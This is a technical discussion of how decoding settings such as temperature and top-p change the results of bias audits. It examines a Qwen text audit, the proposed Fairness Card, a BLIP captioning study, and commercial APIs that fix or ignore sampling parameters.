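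Small numerical differences between computers can change which words are in the nucleus. When Ansari ran the same models on two computers, the most likely number was the same in 96.2 percent of 3,715 comparisons. If the words ranked above a descriptor have a combined probability of almost exactly p, the descriptor could be sampled on one computer but not on the other.

A service may also select or edit the model's captions before users see them. For example, it might generate five captions and show the one that best matches the picture, or remove race and gender words. The calculated curve would still describe the model, but to learn how often users encounter descriptors, the auditor would have to count them in the captions the service displays.

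## Reporting a bias result together with its sampling setting

Two auditors can count descriptors correctly and still disagree about a model if they generated its captions at different settings. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth demonstrated this problem with text. They varied the prompts and the sampling for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a simple rule for flagging bias gave opposite verdicts. They propose the Fairness Card, a standard form for recording the choices behind a bias result.

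### One model, four tasks and two settings

Each prompt described a man or woman who was Christian or Muslim and worked as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. The model had to write a profile of a job applicant, a story, a list of points about a workplace incident, or a personnel memo. The audit used five wordings of each task and generated five texts per prompt at each of two sampling settings, for a total of 3,200 texts.

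Vladimirova and colleagues counted the texts that contained any of 12 words they associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive", "fanatical" and "quiet". They flag the model if more than 5 percent of the texts about any one of the four groups contain such a word. The table gives the highest of the four groups' rates.

| Task | Both settings combined | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 |
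|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Story | 23% | 17% | 29% |
| Workplace incident | 13% | 18% | 8% |
| Personnel memo | 4% | 7% | 2% |

The published verdicts use the combined rates. In stories, all four groups exceed 5 percent. In memos, none does. An auditor who happened to use only stories would flag the model, and one who used only memos would pass it. (The appendix text gives two other figures for memos, 0.5 and 6.5 percent, but its tables agree on 4.)

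Vladimirova and colleagues describe the effect of sampling as smaller but visible. That is accurate for the average over all tasks, where the share of texts with a listed word rose only from 6.9 percent at the less random setting to 8.2 percent at the more random one. But the share rose from 14 to 24 percent in stories, while it fell from 8 to 4.5 percent in incident reports and from 3 to 1.5 percent in memos. The rule flags all four tasks at the less random setting, but at the more random one it does not flag job applicants or memos. The combined figures don't show this difference.

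Those two reversals depend on very few texts. In memos, the highest count for any group fell from 7 texts in 100 to 2. The five texts per prompt may also be nearly identical at a temperature of 0.2, so the seven texts could come from only two prompts. If every text counts as independent, the 95 percent interval for the combined rate runs from 2.0 to 7.7 percent for memos and from 3.8 to 10.8 percent for job applicants. Both intervals include the 5 percent limit, so neither verdict is secure. The interval for stories, 17.7 to 29.3 percent, is well above the limit.

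A separate run measured the effect of the random seed, which determines the computer's random draws. The highest group rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 percent across five seeds. Each group had only 32 texts per seed, so this range is the difference between three texts and four.

The audit can't separate the effects of temperature and top-p because it changed both at once. Suppose a model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. A temperature of 0.2 changes these to about 0.96 and 0.04, so top-p sampling excludes the second word whether p is 0.9 or 0.95, and only the temperature matters. If the probabilities start at 0.62 and 0.38, the same temperature raises the first to about 0.92, and the second word can be sampled at p = 0.95 but not at p = 0.9. Running the two missing combinations would separate the effects but would require another 3,200 texts.

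The word list also limits what the verdicts mean. "Quiet", "emotional" and "traditional" are common in fiction, where they may describe an office or a meal rather than a person, and the stories were longer than the other texts. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the kind of text each one requires. The audit is good evidence that a verdict depends on the protocol, but weaker evidence that the model stereotypes people more in stories than in memos.

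In a smaller test, a Mistral chat model had to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a manager and which was an assistant. With one version of a hint about their hobbies, it chose Elena 25 times and Philippe 13 times out of 50 at the less random setting. At the more random setting, it chose Elena 13 times and Philippe 14 times out of 50. The preference for Elena disappeared, partly because unclear answers rose from 12 to 23. Vladimirova and colleagues call this a reversal, but a difference of one answer is too small to show a preference for Philippe.

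### What a Fairness Card records about sampling

A Fairness Card has eight mandatory fields, covering things such as the model version, the groups compared and the harms considered. The sampling details belong in the evaluation protocol field. The table shows how Vladimirova and colleagues filled in these details for their own audit.

| Item | Entry for the Qwen audit |
|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.2 with top-p 0.9, and temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95 |
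| Length limit | 160 new tokens |
| Seeds | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Samples per prompt | 5 at each setting |
| Changes after generation | Removal of surrounding blank space |
| Refusals | Kept in the results and scored |
| Uncertainty | Highest group rates, but no intervals |

These details are mostly enough to repeat the audit, especially as the code and the texts are public. The appendix leaves top-k and all other unlisted decoding parameters at the software library's defaults, so a reader has to find out what those were in March 2026. The listed seeds help another researcher reproduce the texts, but only with the same software and similar hardware, and they do not replace a measure of uncertainty.

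The paper recommends uncertainty intervals, and the example card shows why they should be required. The card marks memos as "not flagged" at 4 percent without indicating that they could easily have been flagged. It also reports one result per task for both settings combined, although no user receives a mixture of the two. A card should therefore give the result at each setting as well as the list of settings.

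The requirements depend on who makes the claim. An academic card can describe a single version of a model under test conditions. A card for a commercial system also has to cover the decoding defaults, the refusal policy and anything the company does to the output before users see it. *Position* gives the invented example of a chat service with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 and ten samples per prompt.

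Critics could object that the card encourages companies to fill in boxes without changing their practices. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that it standardizes disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, but they accept that a company could still choose flattering prompts. A company could also choose a sampling setting for its low disparity and then disclose it honestly. Choosing the setting before seeing any results would prevent this, and the card already asks auditors to register pass-or-fail limits in advance or justify them.

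### An entry for the BLIP experiment

Most captioning audits don't report the decoding method, as earlier sections showed. Wolfe and Caliskan reported more than most, but their nearly complete account of their experiment still lacks some details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | BLIP with the ViT-Base image encoder and CapFilt-L training data, plus the exact file |
| Pictures | 597 neutral portraits from the *Chicago Face Database*: 109 Asian, 197 Black, 108 Latina/o and 183 White people |
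| Top-p | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Other decoding settings | Temperature and length limits (neither stated in the paper), any top-k limit, and whether temperature comes before the top-p cut |
| Captions | One per portrait at each setting, 2,985 in all, with the seeds and the captions themselves |
| Counting rule | The full list of racial descriptors (not given in the paper), including whether "oriental" counts |
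| Results with known settings | Asian people, 40 of 109 at p = 0.7. Black people, 36 of 197 at p = 0.8. White people, 0 of 183 at every p |
| Uncertainty | 28.2–46.1% for the first result, 13.5–24.3% for the second and 0–1.6% for each zero |

Temperature is the most serious omission for anyone repeating the test, because it can change the descriptor rate even at the same p. A researcher who got different rates from BLIP would not know whether the model, the temperature or chance caused the difference.

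A reader needs all 20 counts, one for each of the four groups at each of the five thresholds, to calculate the difference or ratio between any two groups at any threshold. The paper's text gives only seven of these counts.

A short version for an abstract could read, "As top-p varied from 0.5 to 0.9, BLIP mentioned race in 13 to 37 percent of captions of Asian people and in no captions of White people." This is hardly longer than the published phrase about 36 percent, and it shows that the figure depends on top-p.

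The same p can restrict two models by different amounts, so using it for both does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a newer captioner gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 at most steps, p = 0.9 makes it behave almost like greedy decoding, while BLIP may still have several words to choose from. Comparing the models over a range of p, or each at the setting its users receive, avoids this problem.

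### Which setting to report

Someone who reports only the threshold that suits their case can make a model look less or more biased than it usually is. In the constructed example with groups A and B, a developer could report no disparity by giving only the result at p = 0.6. A critic could give only the result at p = 0.7, where captions mention group A but never group B.

Quoting only the maximum has a similar problem. BLIP's peak of 37 percent is the highest result from five settings, so it is unfair to compare it with another model's result from a single setting. But the maximum can also make a model look better than it should. Given only the 37 percent figure, a blind user who wants to know about the people in a picture might expect more informative captions than BLIP would produce at most settings.

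Measuring bias at one fixed setting, such as greedy decoding, takes little compute and lets researchers compare many models, but users may never receive captions generated that way.

If a description service always uses p = 0.9, an audit at 0.9 covers the only setting its users encounter. This is a strong argument for reporting bias at the deployed setting alone, since a sweep would add little for someone deciding whether to use that service. However, the result is valid only until the company changes the setting, and it doesn't carry over to a model that people download and run themselves, such as BLIP, which has no single deployed setting.

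A sweep over several thresholds suits such a model because each user can find the result closest to their own setting. For BLIP, a sweep of five thresholds required fewer than 3,000 short captions. A sweep takes more compute when an auditor wants many captions per picture or tests a large model, although the reweighting method described in the previous section can reuse one set of captions for every threshold. The sweep should extend to p = 1 to include descriptors that become available only above 0.9.

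**The worst case** suits a regulator who wants a limit that holds at any setting a company chooses. Reporting it requires first deciding what counts as worse. The worst setting is the one with the largest disparity if the harm is singling out one group, but it may be the one with the lowest descriptor rates if the harm is leaving out information that users want.

Chance also pushes the worst result upwards. If a model's true rate were 4 percent for all four groups, an audit using the rule from the Qwen audit and 100 independent texts per group would find at least one group above 5 percent about 61 percent of the time. If the auditor tested five settings and kept the highest rate, that figure would rise to about 99 percent. An auditor can avoid most of this error by using one set of texts to find the worst setting and a new set to measure the rate there.

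For a service, the headline result should come from the top-p setting the service uses. For a model that anyone can download, testing a range of top-p values is the better default. A single figure is still useful in a summary if the auditor chose the setting in advance and reports it beside the figure.

### When the provider fixes the setting

Many commercial models no longer let an auditor choose the sampling settings. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for hidden biases in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95, a seed of 42 and a limit of 6,000 tokens. They also used OpenAI models to help run the audit, and note that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

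GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are exceptions to this limit because they accept both temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra, which can caption images, seems not to let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max", with no "none". According to LiteLLM, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept temperature while reasoning is on. Neither page gives a rule for top-p. According to NVIDIA, most OpenAI reasoning models reject temperature but some accept top-p, so an auditor has to check each model.

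Anthropic has restricted users' choice of sampling settings in steps. In 2025, it let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. A threshold of 0.99 removes at most 1 percent of the probability at each step, so varying top-p within that range would reveal very little about its effect on bias. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error.

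Google ignores all three parameters in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says later generations will return an error instead. The stated rule covers all future Gemini releases, which would include Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026.

An auditor who gets an error knows that the setting did not apply. When a provider ignores the value instead, an auditor could request captions at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, find the same descriptor rate and conclude that the threshold has no effect. Intermediaries create the same risk. For example, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 will ignore sampling parameters. To check for this, an auditor can request captions for the same image 20 times at p = 0.1 and 20 times with no value. If the captions vary just as much at 0.1, the provider is probably ignoring the parameter.

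A provider's fixed setting may still truncate the distribution. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and does not let users change the temperature. Google states in its notice that it ignores the user's value, but does not state what value it uses instead. When the value is undisclosed, an auditor should write "provider's setting, value unknown" rather than assume p = 1.

Reporting "provider defaults" is sometimes enough. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) used a temperature of 0 and left all other settings at their defaults. If a model really uses greedy decoding at that temperature, the top-p value makes no difference. For sampled captions, "provider defaults" leaves out the top-p value, which could change the result.

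An outside auditor can still measure how often a closed model mentions race or gender at the provider's setting, by requesting many captions of each picture in separate requests with no sampling parameters. This result is the relevant one for users of the same interface, because they can't change the setting either. The auditor can also compare groups, calculate intervals and test other prompts, but can't measure how the rate changes with the threshold. Reweighting the captions to estimate that change would require the token probabilities, which OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only with reasoning off. Tests on a similar open model could show what such a curve looks like, but not where the closed model would lie on it.

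In place of p, the report should then give the exact model name, the date, the interface, any system instructions and the reasoning level. The model name alone can mislead. Google now sends requests for the retired Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an auditor who repeats an old test under the old name receives captions from a different model. Users can still change the reasoning level, so an auditor could caption the same portraits at each level and compare the descriptor rates, as with top-p in an open model.
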